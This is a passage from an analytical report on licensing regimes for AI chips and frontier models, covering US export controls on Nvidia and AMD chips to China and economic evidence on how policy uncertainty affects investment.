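In one version, every chip enforces the same rules. For example, a chip might refuse to join a cluster above a certain size unless the owner proved they met published security conditions. Buyers would not have to apply for permission, so they would face little uncertainty about the criteria or timing. They would still face the risk that whoever signs the software updates could change the rules for every chip already sold. A designer could make the rules permanent, but then a badly chosen limit would last as long as the chip.

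In the other version, each chip needs its own licence, which might last a year. Officials could refuse to renew it if the owner resold the chip or let a forbidden customer use it. They might approve more sales with this power, because they could correct a mistake after delivery. But the buyer would face the problem Kydland and Prescott described, since officials could demand new conditions at each renewal, after the buyer had paid for the chip.

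A refusal would also cost the buyer more than it does today. If the chips stopped working, the cloud company's cluster would be worth nothing without its licence, rather than $40 million. The company would then build at once only if the chance that the licence would hold were at least about 96%, up from 93%. Foreign buyers that feared losing their chips in a diplomatic dispute would have a strong reason to develop substitutes.

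Expiring licences are hard to combine with default permission. If a chip stops working when its licence isn't renewed, an official can refuse permission by doing nothing. If it runs until it receives an order to stop, its owner can block the order by disconnecting the chip from the network. A government could compromise by issuing licences that last several years and renew automatically unless a court objects.

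### Triggers that may be too high

Tech Times UK reported that critics of Anthropic's draft called it autocratic and argued that it let technology firms decide how many deaths were acceptable. The draft's figures refer to harm that officials foresee, so the government could act before anyone died. But a model that threatened 40 lives would still fall below the limit. The FRONTIER Act counts only harm from a single incident, so a model that contributed to many separate deaths might never reach its limit either.

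The word "imminent" may exclude more cases than the numbers do. A model with a 1% chance of causing 100,000 deaths at some point in the next few years has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, but a judge might not find the threat imminent. By the time the danger was clear, the developer might already have published the model's weights. The government could then order the developer to stop distributing them but couldn't recall the existing copies.

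In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and organisations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They also argued that models needed more examination before companies deployed them, even internally. These measures would address dangers that regulators might catch too late if they relied on an emergency power. The measures would also bring the regime closer to licensing if a developer had to pass the examination before release.

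Congress could meet some of these objections without making the law less predictable. Lowering the limit from $1 billion to $100 million would make the law stricter but leave it just as clear to developers. Removing "imminent" would be a bigger change, because officials could then act on long-range forecasts that developers would find hard to anticipate.

### The case against any licensing

Others object to giving the government this power at all. Some also distrust the companies that ask for regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic's draft bill, which came a year later, gives this charge some support, because the company wrote the conditions under which the government could stop it.

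Safety rules can also protect large companies from competition. If a yearly audit costs $5 million, three years of audits cost $15 million. That is 0.3% of revenue for a developer that earned $5 billion over the period, but 30% for one that earned $50 million. The July FRONTIER Act limits this problem because its audit requirement applies only to companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For those companies, the audits would add up to at most 1.5% of that spending. This objection is stronger against a licence that every developer would need.

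Opponents of licensing can also argue that existing laws deal with most harms where they occur. A medical regulator can judge an AI tool that diagnoses patients without controlling the general model behind it. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, favours this approach by default but still supports concrete security requirements for training and meaningful access for independent evaluators. However, industry regulators would have little chance to stop a model from escaping its developer's control before anyone had used it in their industry.

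An emergency power might also grow. Congress could lower the triggers after an accident, or officials could renew orders until a temporary suspension became a permanent ban. Someone who expects this might reasonably prefer no power at all to one whose limits may not last.

But the government can intervene even without a licensing law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump remained opposed to regulation, yet three months earlier his administration's export restrictions had interrupted access to Anthropic's models. Developers that want to be sure they can release a model would need Congress to restrict the government's existing powers, as Anthropic's draft would.

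## Does uncertain policy delay investment? Evidence from other industries

In theory, a firm should postpone an irreversible investment if it expects to learn soon whether officials will allow it. Economists have tested this on thousands of companies, nearly all of them outside AI. Most studies find that firms spend less on buildings and equipment when policy is uncertain, though the drop is often less than a tenth. The evidence on research spending is mixed, and some studies find that such spending rises.

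### Counting newspaper articles

Researchers cannot observe uncertainty directly, so they measure something that moves with it. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) counted articles in ten leading American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty, and a policy term such as "regulation" or "White House", then divided each newspaper's count by the number of articles it published that month. To check the method, they had trained students read 12,000 articles. An index based on the students' judgement had a correlation of 0.86 with the computer-generated one.

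The policy uncertainty index is the same for all American firms in any given quarter, so Baker and colleagues tested whether some firms reacted to it more than others. They compared industries that sell a lot to the federal government with those that sell little, using data on more than 21,000 listed companies from 1985 to 2012. The index rose by 135% between 2006 and 2012. They estimate that a rise of that size would cut quarterly investment by about a sixth of the median rate at a firm that makes a quarter of its sales to the government. They found no clear fall in sales, which fits the theory, because a firm that postpones a new factory can keep running its old ones.

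Baker and colleagues also built indices of uncertainty for particular areas of policy. Investment fell at healthcare companies when health policy became more uncertain, and at financial companies when financial regulation did. Financial companies sell almost nothing to the federal government, so their result is a closer comparison for licensing, where companies need the government's permission rather than its business. But the fall in their investment was small. Uncertainty about national security policy had no clear effect on investment by defence companies.

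Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion used an earlier version of the index, which also included expiring tax provisions and disagreement among forecasters. According to *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)* (Szudejko, 2016), they studied 10,278 American firms from 1987 to 2013 and estimated that doubling policy uncertainty reduces investment rates by about 8.7% on average. A firm that would have invested $100 million in a quarter would therefore invest about $91 million.

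Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017) reports that the negative effect on investment grows for four or five quarters and can last for eight. Firms then invest more to catch up, but the rebound takes two to three years, much slower than the immediate burst in Stokey's model.

Gulen and Ion found that policy uncertainty had a significantly stronger effect on investments that were harder to reverse, as real options theory predicts. Jirasavetakul and Spilimbergo found the same pattern across Turkish industries in *Economic Policy Uncertainty in Turkey*. The evidence isn't conclusive, because industries with equipment that is hard to resell may also suffer more in a recession.

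### Bad times or uncertain times?

Gulen and Ion estimate that policy uncertainty may explain almost a third of the 32% fall in investment around the 2008 financial crisis. But firms were also losing customers, and governments were debating emergency measures because of the crisis. When a downturn causes both policy uncertainty and low investment, the two will move together even if neither affects the other. This is the identification problem, the difficulty of isolating the effect of one cause when several change at once.

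News indices also mix uncertainty about policy with expectations of stricter policy, and this weakness matters more for licensing. An article reporting that Congress may ban a product makes policy look less predictable, but it also leads firms to expect stricter policy. The earlier example of the cloud company with a $100 million cluster shows why the two are hard to separate. The table gives the company's best choice if waiting a year will reveal the licensing decision, and if waiting will reveal nothing.

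| Chance that the licence holds | Average profit from building today ($ million) | Decision comes in a year | Nothing to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44.5 | Build | Build |
| 60% | 6.0 | Wait | Build |
| 50% | −5.0 | Wait | Don't build |

If the chance falls from 95% to 60%, the company stops building only because it can learn something by waiting. If it falls to 50%, the company would stop even if waiting taught it nothing, because the project is no longer profitable on average. A researcher who saw only a worrying newspaper article and a cancelled order couldn't tell these cases apart.

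An ideal test would change the uncertainty but leave the average outcome the same. With a 60% chance of being worth $150 million and a 40% chance of being worth $40 million, the cluster is worth $106 million on average. A company facing those odds would wait, while one certain of getting $106 million would build at once. Economists call this kind of increase in risk, with no change in the average, a mean-preserving spread, and Campello and Kankanhalli (2022), in *Corporate Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, use it to define an increase in uncertainty. They also suggest looking at other decisions to distinguish uncertainty from worse prospects. A firm with worse prospects should sell more of its old plants, but an uncertain firm should keep them, because a sale is also costly to reverse.

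Baker and colleagues tested how much of their result might reflect pessimism. In their estimates for the whole US economy, a rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012 came before a fall of about 6% in investment and 1.1% in industrial production. When they added a measure of consumer confidence, the estimated effect on industrial production shrank by a third or by half, depending on whether they assumed the index or confidence moved first. Pessimism is less of a problem for their comparisons between firms, because a slump that hits every firm equally doesn't change the differences between them.

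#### Oil and gas companies

In *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023) tried to measure the expected strictness of climate policy separately from uncertainty about it. They used transcripts of calls between companies and investors to measure how exposed each firm was to climate policy and how much risk it saw in that policy. Their sample included 117 oil and gas companies, which produce about 40% of the world's oil. A typical increase in exposure reduced a company's investment by around 3%, and a typical increase in uncertainty by around 4%.

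On these figures, unpredictability does at least as much damage as strictness. But executives who expect harsher rules probably also talk more about risk, so the two measures may overlap. The study covers climate policy in general, so it can't show how a company responds while it waits for a decision on a particular drilling permit.

Bogmans and colleagues found that oil companies cut investment ahead of restrictions, rather than extracting more oil early the way chip buyers might stockpile before a ban. One likely reason is that a new oil well takes years to pay for itself, so much of its income would come after the restrictions began.

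### Elections as a natural experiment

National elections make policy uncertain, and their dates usually have little to do with the state of the economy. Julio and Yook (2012), in *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles*, found that firms invest 4.8% less on average in election years than in other years, after allowing for economic conditions and growth opportunities. Their sample covered 48 countries from 1980 to 2005, according to Calabria (2011) in *Political Uncertainty and Investment*.

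An early version of the paper reported that firms' cash holdings rose by 5.4% in the year before an election, and that investment fell further when the vote was close. Both results suggest firms were holding money back until they knew who would govern. London Business School's *Looming US elections may slow corporate investments* adds that the effect was stronger when large policy changes were possible.

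Election timing separates the effect of uncertainty from that of a weak economy better than a news index does, although some governments can call an election early when the economy is doing well. It doesn't fully separate the effect of unpredictable policy from that of strict policy. Calabria notes that investment fell further when people saw the incumbent as friendly to markets. Firms in those countries had more reason to expect worse policy after the vote, which may have discouraged some from investing even if they had nothing to gain by waiting.

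An election also ends on a known date, after which firms know the winner and can decide whether to invest. In Stokey's model, this situation causes firms to pause investment. Under the January 2026 rule, licensing decisions have no deadline, so the evidence from elections may overstate how much chip exporters delay projects and understate how many they drop.

### When a tariff threat disappeared

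Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão studied a case in which the threat of higher tariffs disappeared but actual tariffs barely changed. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Chinese exporters paid America's normal low tariffs, but only because the US renewed that treatment every year. If it had refused, the average tariff would have risen from about 4% to about 31%. After China joined, the US made the low tariffs permanent.

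In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017), Handley and Limão compared products that had faced the threat of a large tariff increase with products that had faced the threat of a small one. After the threat ended, exports grew more for products that had faced the larger increase. They estimate that the end of the threat accounted for over a third of the growth in China's exports to the US between 2000 and 2005. Entering a foreign market often requires spending that exporters can't recover if they leave, so a threatened tariff can keep them out even if no government ever imposes it.

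This is the closest parallel to a chip licence that officials might revoke, but removing the threat also lowered the tariff that exporters could expect. If they saw a 10% chance each year that Washington would refuse, their expected tariff was 6.7%, and it fell to 4% when the threat ended. Part of the growth in exports may therefore come from a better average outcome rather than less uncertainty, as it would if a government loosened its licensing policy. China was also reforming its own economy at the time, and the comparison between products accounts for this only if the reforms didn't favour the products that had faced the greatest threat.

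The result also doesn't show that exporters had been waiting. Because the threat returned every year, they had little reason to expect a final answer soon, and some may have decided that the American market wasn't worth entering.

### First in line at the regulator

Medical devices are a closer comparison for frontier AI models because the maker of a high-risk device needs approval before selling it. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) used American approval records to compare the first company to enter a new device market with later entrants. The first company spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for the first company and 21 for a later entrant.

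Stern found that approval times had little to do with how technically novel a device was, but fell considerably once the regulator published objective guidelines for that type of device. This suggests that pioneers waited partly because officials hadn't yet settled what evidence to ask for, and not just because new technology takes longer to check. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if a long wait strains their finances more.

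Regulators tend to publish guidelines after gaining experience with a type of device, and that experience alone might make them faster. So the study can't prove that publishing guidelines early would have saved as much time. It also measures how long firms waited more directly than how much investment they abandoned because of the wait. Still, it offers better evidence on written criteria than the studies of newspapers or elections, because it follows actual applications.

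A similar delay could make a profitable AI model lose money. The model in the earlier example costs $100 million and earns $150 million in its single year on the market. If review delayed its release by 7.2 months but didn't delay its replacement, it would earn only $60 million. Developers of the most advanced models are also the most likely to be pioneers, because their models have abilities officials haven't seen before.

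### Research can rise while construction falls

Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2015), in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, studied elections for US state governors from 1976 to 2013. They could compare firms facing an election with others in the same national economy because states vote in different years. They found that the ratio of firms' research and development spending to their total assets was 4.6% higher in election years. The rise came mainly from close elections, and it was larger for firms with more competitors.

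Firms had fewer assets because they bought less equipment, but this can explain little of the rise in research spending as a share of assets. If a firm normally spent a tenth of its total assets on equipment each year and cut that spending by 4.8%, its assets would be only about 0.5% lower.

Research rose even more before elections in which term limits barred the incumbent from running. Governors who can't run again have less reason to boost the economy to win votes, so this result counts against vote-seeking as the cause of the increase. The paper's explanation is that firms do research in stages, so they can abandon a project if policy turns out badly, and that a rival may get there first if they wait.

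Other studies disagree. *Political Regimes, Investment and Electoral Uncertainty* (Marcelin, Stephen and colleagues, 2019) found that investment in intangible assets, a broader category than research, fell by 4.36% in years with parliamentary elections. In their review, Campello and Kankanhalli describe the evidence on innovation as mixed but report general agreement that uncertainty reduces spending on fixed capital.

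#### Environmental rules

The same disagreement appears in recent work on environmental policy. In *Waiting or Acting*, Wang found that polluting American firms filed more green patents when climate policy became more uncertain. Firms' innovation might also influence climate policy, so Wang looked only at changes in uncertainty linked to how divided the House of Representatives had been on environmental votes two years earlier. The effect was small. A typical rise in uncertainty increased green patenting by roughly 3% to 8% of its normal variation, depending on the other factors included in the calculation.

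*Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, examines environmental subsidies to Chinese firms. The weather changes air pollution from year to year, which changes how officials hand out the subsidies. In cities where the weather made subsidies more uncertain, firms spent less on green research, employed fewer researchers and applied for fewer patents. Firms cannot influence the weather, so reverse causation is less of a worry than in most studies.

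The two results may be compatible, because the firms faced different risks. A green patent can protect a polluting firm if rules become strict, so the threat of strict rules makes the patent more valuable. A firm that counts on a subsidy to pay for research has less reason to start if the subsidy may not arrive. Uncertain rules would probably give an AI developer more reason to do research that could help it comply, and less reason to do research whose results officials might forbid it to use.

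This explanation doesn't resolve everything. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026) also tried to isolate changes in uncertainty about American climate policy that were not caused by the economy. They found that both investment and research fell more at firms more exposed to climate policy. That is hard to reconcile with Wang's result unless firms moved money from other research into green projects.

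Uncertainty can also change the kind of investment firms make. Ceccarelli, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Investment Irreversibility*, examined business contracts in countries that price carbon emissions. They classed supply contracts as fairly reversible, and joint ventures and research partnerships as less so. Carbon pricing alone mainly encouraged supply contracts. Firms formed more joint ventures and research partnerships where politics was also stable. Stable countries differ from unstable ones in many other ways, which may explain part of this gap.

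Emissions relative to firm size also fell further after irreversible investments than after reversible ones. For a cloud company, the reversible option would be to rent computing power on a short contract instead of building a data centre. Its total spending might look healthy even though it had avoided any long commitment.

### A few rich firms in a race

The finding that firms postpone fixed investment probably applies to data centres that need a licence, but the percentages don't, because they are averages across thousands of firms, many of which depend only slightly on the policy in question. If a cloud company planned to spend a tenth of its investment budget on clusters that need a licence, and paused all of them, its total investment would fall by 10%, but its investment in the licensed market would fall by 100%. The company might instead spend the money in another country, in which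 case its total investment wouldn't fall.

Uncertain policy may delay investment less when firms face competition. Bonaime, Gulen and Ion (2017), in *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?*, found that policy uncertainty had a smaller effect on deals that competition kept firms from postponing. Frontier developers that fear falling behind are in a similar position, so uncertain rules may do little to slow their research. They can more easily delay entering a country or releasing a product, unless a rival would take those customers.

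Uncertainty can also reduce investment by making it more expensive to raise money, according to research that Baker and colleagues cite. A chip designer with large profits can largely avoid that cost, but a young cloud company that borrows to buy chips can't. The same licensing regime could therefore delay the smaller company's data centre while leaving the larger one's plans unchanged.

The small number of firms also makes the effect hard to measure. With only five frontier developers, one firm's unrelated investment decision could hide the whole effect of a policy, whereas it would hardly change the average across thousands of companies. Large AI firms can also influence the rules they face, whereas no firm sets the date of an election. If officials loosen a chip rule because a company has threatened to cut investment, the investment plan has caused the policy change. A researcher would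 need to know what each company planned before it heard about the rule, and which of its projects needed a licence.

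## What chip sellers and buyers did under changing licences

Chip licensing affects so few companies that their own accounts are better evidence than an average across thousands of firms. In 2025 and 2026 Nvidia reported what it sold in China before and after each change in US policy, how much inventory it wrote off, and when it stopped shipping. In the same period, Chinese officials began to discourage companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so a fall in sales doesn't by itself show that uncertain licensing deterred anyone.

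### The H20 and the cost of surprise

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below the limits that BIS published in October 2023, so an exporter could tell from the data sheet that the chip needed no licence. But BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely.

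Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It couldn't deliver another $2.5 billion before the quarter ended, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it held and parts it had ordered that it could no longer sell in China. The charge was less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected because it found other uses for some of the materials.

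If officials had announced the same ban a year earlier, Nvidia would still have lost the sales, but it could have run down its stock and stopped ordering parts. Most of its $4.5 billion charge therefore came from the lack of notice rather than the strictness of the ban. AMD took a similar charge of about $800 million on its MI308 chip.

In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had assured it that it would grant licences for its H20 chip. Reuters reported that Nvidia then ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC. In August, after Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip, The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on it. Nvidia also warned investors that month that US officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales but hadn't published a regulation requiring it.

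The table sets the sales Nvidia reported beside both governments' positions. The last row is for the H200, a more powerful chip.

| Nvidia's quarter | US position | Chinese position | Reported sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | No licence needed for the H20 until 9 April | No known obstacle | $4.6 billion |
| May to July 2025 | Licence needed, none granted | No known obstacle until the end of July | None to customers in China |
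| August to October 2025 | Some licences granted | Officials discouraged purchases | About $50 million |
| August to October 2026 | H200 licences granted | Officials limited imports | $2.4 billion |

US refusal explains the second row but not most of the third, because Nvidia had licences for some customers and still sold only about 1% as much as in early 2025. China's position is the likelier cause. Buyers who had suddenly lost their supply in April also had reason not to depend on the H20 again in August, and sales figures can't separate the effect of that distrust from the effect of official pressure.

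Nvidia and AMD later sold some of the stock they had written off. Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of its charge. AMD reversed about $360 million of its charge in the last quarter of 2025, when it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China. A company that keeps its unsold chips can still sell them if the policy changes, so the first write-off can overstate the final loss.

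### Paying for chips before permission arrives

Chips take months to make, so a seller often has to order them before it knows whether it can deliver them. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $27,000. If the seller gets the licence, it gains $17,000. If it doesn't, and nobody else wants the chip, it loses $10,000. Ordering the chip early pays only if the chance of a licence is above 37%. If the seller could recover half the chip's cost in another market, a 23% chance would be enough.

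The seller can also pass the risk to the buyer by requiring non-refundable payment in advance. The seller then profits however unlikely a licence is. The buyer risks $27,000, so with a 60% chance of a licence, it should order only if it values the chip at more than $45,000.

Reuters reported in January 2026 that Nvidia was asking Chinese buyers of the H200 for full payment in advance, with no right to cancel. Nvidia denied this and said it would never make customers pay for products they didn't receive. According to Reuters, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. If the report about payment was right, buyers bore the risk of decisions by the US and Chinese governments.

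Nvidia could also limit its losses by making other chips. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had moved capacity at TSMC from H200s meant for China to its newer Vera Rubin chips. This hedge costs little when other customers want every chip a company can make. Uncertainty over China may therefore have changed where Nvidia's chips went without reducing how many it made.

Buyers can hedge by stockpiling. The Information reported that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, just before the licence requirement. That is more than twice the $7.1 billion that Nvidia sold or had ready to deliver that quarter. The timing fits the earlier example, in which a buyer stockpiles if it sees more than a 20% chance of a ban. But Chinese demand for AI chips was also rising after the developer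 DeepSeek's success in January. Some of these companies would probably have placed large orders even if they had expected H20s to stay available for years.

### Approved but not shipped

The best evidence on case-by-case review comes from licence records for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish them on 19 November 2026, using a power in the Export Control Reform Act. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) put the number of chips that companies had asked to sell to China at 3.4 million. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

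The 26% figure counts chips, not applications, so it isn't each applicant's chance of approval. BIS may have refused some orders, cut others and left others undecided. Exporters that expect officials to cut their orders also have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the 3.4 million may overstate demand. BIS had also said in January that exports of each chip to China couldn't exceed half of that chip's US sales. Exporters could work out that limit themselves, so part of the gap may reflect a strict published rule and not unpredictable officials.

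On 11 May 2026, five months after President Trump announced that H200 sales could go ahead, the records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped". Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that review and licensing took "more than half a year". That is longer than the time between the announcement and 11 May, so Nvidia must be counting from before the announcement or to a later date.

A six-month delay matters more for a chip than for most products. At the 10% discount rate used for the cloud company, it reduces a project's value by about 5%. The loss is larger when newer chips will make a batch obsolete on the same date whenever it arrives. If that batch would have earned its buyer $150 million evenly over three years, a six-month delay costs $25 million, a sixth of its income. A Chinese cloud company in that position might sensibly give up on the H200 even if it was sure of eventually getting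 a licence.

#### Was the review worth the wait?

Supporters of case-by-case review accept delay because officials can use the time to find out who the buyers are. The House records led both parties to question whether officials had done so. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said Nvidia's applications named two suspected "smuggling fronts", Maginfra and New Matrix. The New York Times found that both had empty offices and links to sanctioned companies. Mast did not make clear whether BIS had approved any sale involving them. The committee's leading Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said BIS seemed to have approved licences "with little scrutiny".

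The committee also said that every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". This rating was in the companies' applications, so it may be the exporters' assessment of their own customers rather than the officials' conclusion.

Inquisitr reported approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These add up to 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. All four companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, so officials couldn't have checked those names against the list. BIS could have decided the other applications in minutes under a published rule that excluded listed companies.

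BIS replied that several agencies take part in its decisions and that Congress had also received information about refusals. Nvidia said that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought that approving about one chip in four showed that officials weren't approving everything. A low approval rate shows that a review is strict, but judging its accuracy would require comparing the buyers BIS accepted with those it turned away.

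#### Why Nvidia stopped

Nvidia eventually shipped some of the chips. Its revenue from H200s and related chips in China was $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its reported total of $115.8 billion. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, or a tenth of the number BIS had approved. The estimate is rough because prices may have changed since January.

Fewer chips were sold than the US approved, which US refusals can't explain. Patrick Moorhead, of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, said sales were limited because Beijing hadn't authorised imports. US licence conditions may also have slowed deliveries, because a laboratory had to review every shipment and sellers had to supply American customers first.

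On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data centre sales out of its next quarterly forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). A company that leaves such sales out of its forecast can treat any it later makes as a bonus, and needn't build stock or promise investors income that depends on two governments.

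Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval. If it had mainly feared losing its licences, it should have shipped as many chips as it could while they lasted, so its decision points to weak orders from China or to political pressure at home. The company was under unusual scrutiny that week. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned a few days earlier, and news coverage was highlighting the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A company may decline to use a valid licence if it expects Congress to punish it for doing so, and no published licensing criteria would remove that risk.

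### A rule that nobody enforced or repealed

Exporters of other chips had trouble finding out what the law was. Miller Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) noted that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations more than a year after BIS said it would not enforce the rule.

Since November 2023 an exporter had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new section of the regulations that covered the whole world. When BIS said it wouldn't enforce the new rule, exporters couldn't easily tell whether the older requirement still applied.

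On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a licence, because the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS wrote that it had recently received questions on the point, so at least some companies had been unsure. This uncertainty gave an advantage to companies more willing to risk breaking the law. They could have shipped the chips and argued that BIS had stopped enforcing the text, while a cautious exporter would have applied for a licence or refused the order.

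Under BIS's guidance, genuine data centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations could keep using chips they already had "until further notice", but they didn't know how long that would be. An operator deciding whether to expand had little reason to wait for an answer, because BIS had given no date for one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also suspended some rules without repealing them. In September 2025 it extended some of its controls from listed foreign companies to businesses those companies own, then suspended the change for a year in November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. This gave exporters two more months to sell to customers owned by listed companies. In the stockpiling example, a deadline like this encourages buyers to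 order early, whether or not the controls then resume.

Chip manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless there is good reason to think otherwise. One way for a designer to avoid this presumption is to get approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In April 2026 the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers about eight more months to apply, until 31 December. In November, six weeks before the new deadline, BIS narrowed the other ways in which designers in some countries could overcome the presumption. A designer that had used the extra time to put off applying could then have fewer alternatives.

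### Permission for one year at a time

Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China with American equipment. For years they could import it under a standing approval called validated end-user status, which BIS withdrew effective at the end of 2025. BIS said it planned to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade their technology. It expected the change to bring about 1,000 more licence applications a year. At the end of December, Reuters reported that the US had granted both companies annual licences for 2026.

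An annual licence gives less protection than a standing approval even if officials always renew it. Suppose a machine costs $100 million, earns $30 million a year for five years, and can't run without licensed spare parts. With permanent permission it earns $150 million. If officials have a 90% chance of renewing the licence each year, its expected income is:

30 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ 123

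The company still buys the machine. At a 70% chance of renewal, the expected income falls to about $83 million and it does not buy. The break-even chance is close to 80%, before discounting future income. Uncertain renewal mainly rules out machines that take a long time to pay for themselves.

Annual licences can't explain why either company would not expand its Chinese plants, because BIS had already said it would refuse licences for expansion. The fair test of annual licences is whether the companies spent less on maintaining and replacing equipment that BIS was willing to license.

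### Renting chips in a third country

A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could still rent one abroad. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The largest figure is for Megaspeed, a company that US policymakers were scrutinising over possible links to the Chinese government. CyberScoop described reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia had made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. If they did, that would be smuggling rather than renting, so the $12 billion isn't a measure of lawful rentals.

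Refusal explains much of this demand better than uncertainty does. BIS didn't allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, and Chinese buyers knew that. A clear ban would have sent the same customers abroad. Uncertainty may have affected whether they rented capacity or built their own data centres, because a company that rents can leave when its contract ends, while one that builds is still tied to the site if the rules change.

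Data centre owners took on that risk instead. Their customers could leave, but the owners had already paid for buildings and chips based on BIS's long-standing position that renting out computing power needed no licence. BIS changed that position in November 2026. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the Select Committee on the CCP, quoted the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcoming the end of loopholes that China had exploited "for years". Owners could reply that they had relied on BIS's own interpretation of the law.

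### What the November 2026 rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), closed much of this route. Its limit of 12 million TPP for companies based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country equals about 760 H200-class chips at 15,800 TPP each. The Indonesian project's 2,300 Blackwell chips, at roughly 36,000 TPP each, would total about 83 million TPP, about seven times the limit.

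The limit applies to the total that a data centre supplies to all such companies. If three Chinese customers each rent 300 H200-class chips, none exceeds the limit alone, but together they use about 14 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence. The operator can't avoid the licence requirement by dividing the chips between two connected sites. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one.

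Renting remains possible below the limit. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Above the limit, officials decide case by case. Oddly, a Chinese company that wants its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, but a Malaysian company that wants to rent it the same number of chips gets a case-by-case review.

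#### Ninety days

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit and want to continue have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule gives the 90 days to these data centres, although CyberScoop reported that the period applied to companies with pending chip sales. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions.

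Ninety days is half the time Nvidia says it took to get its H200 licences. If officials worked at the same speed, an operator that applied on the first day would still be waiting at the deadline, and would have to cut off its Chinese customers or accept an unspecified penalty. Public comments close on 19 January, which leaves BIS about four weeks to correct any mistake before the deadline.

An operator in those weeks faces a short period of uncertainty with a known end date, which should cause a pause in Stokey's model. It would probably put off new chip orders and sign no long contracts with Chinese customers until officials decide. It may also look for other customers. If it finds them, its Chinese customers could lose their place even if the licence arrives, because the operator can't simply take back chips it has promised to someone else.

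#### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. The requirement applies even if a data centre has no Chinese customers. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the licence if the exporter files certain reports.

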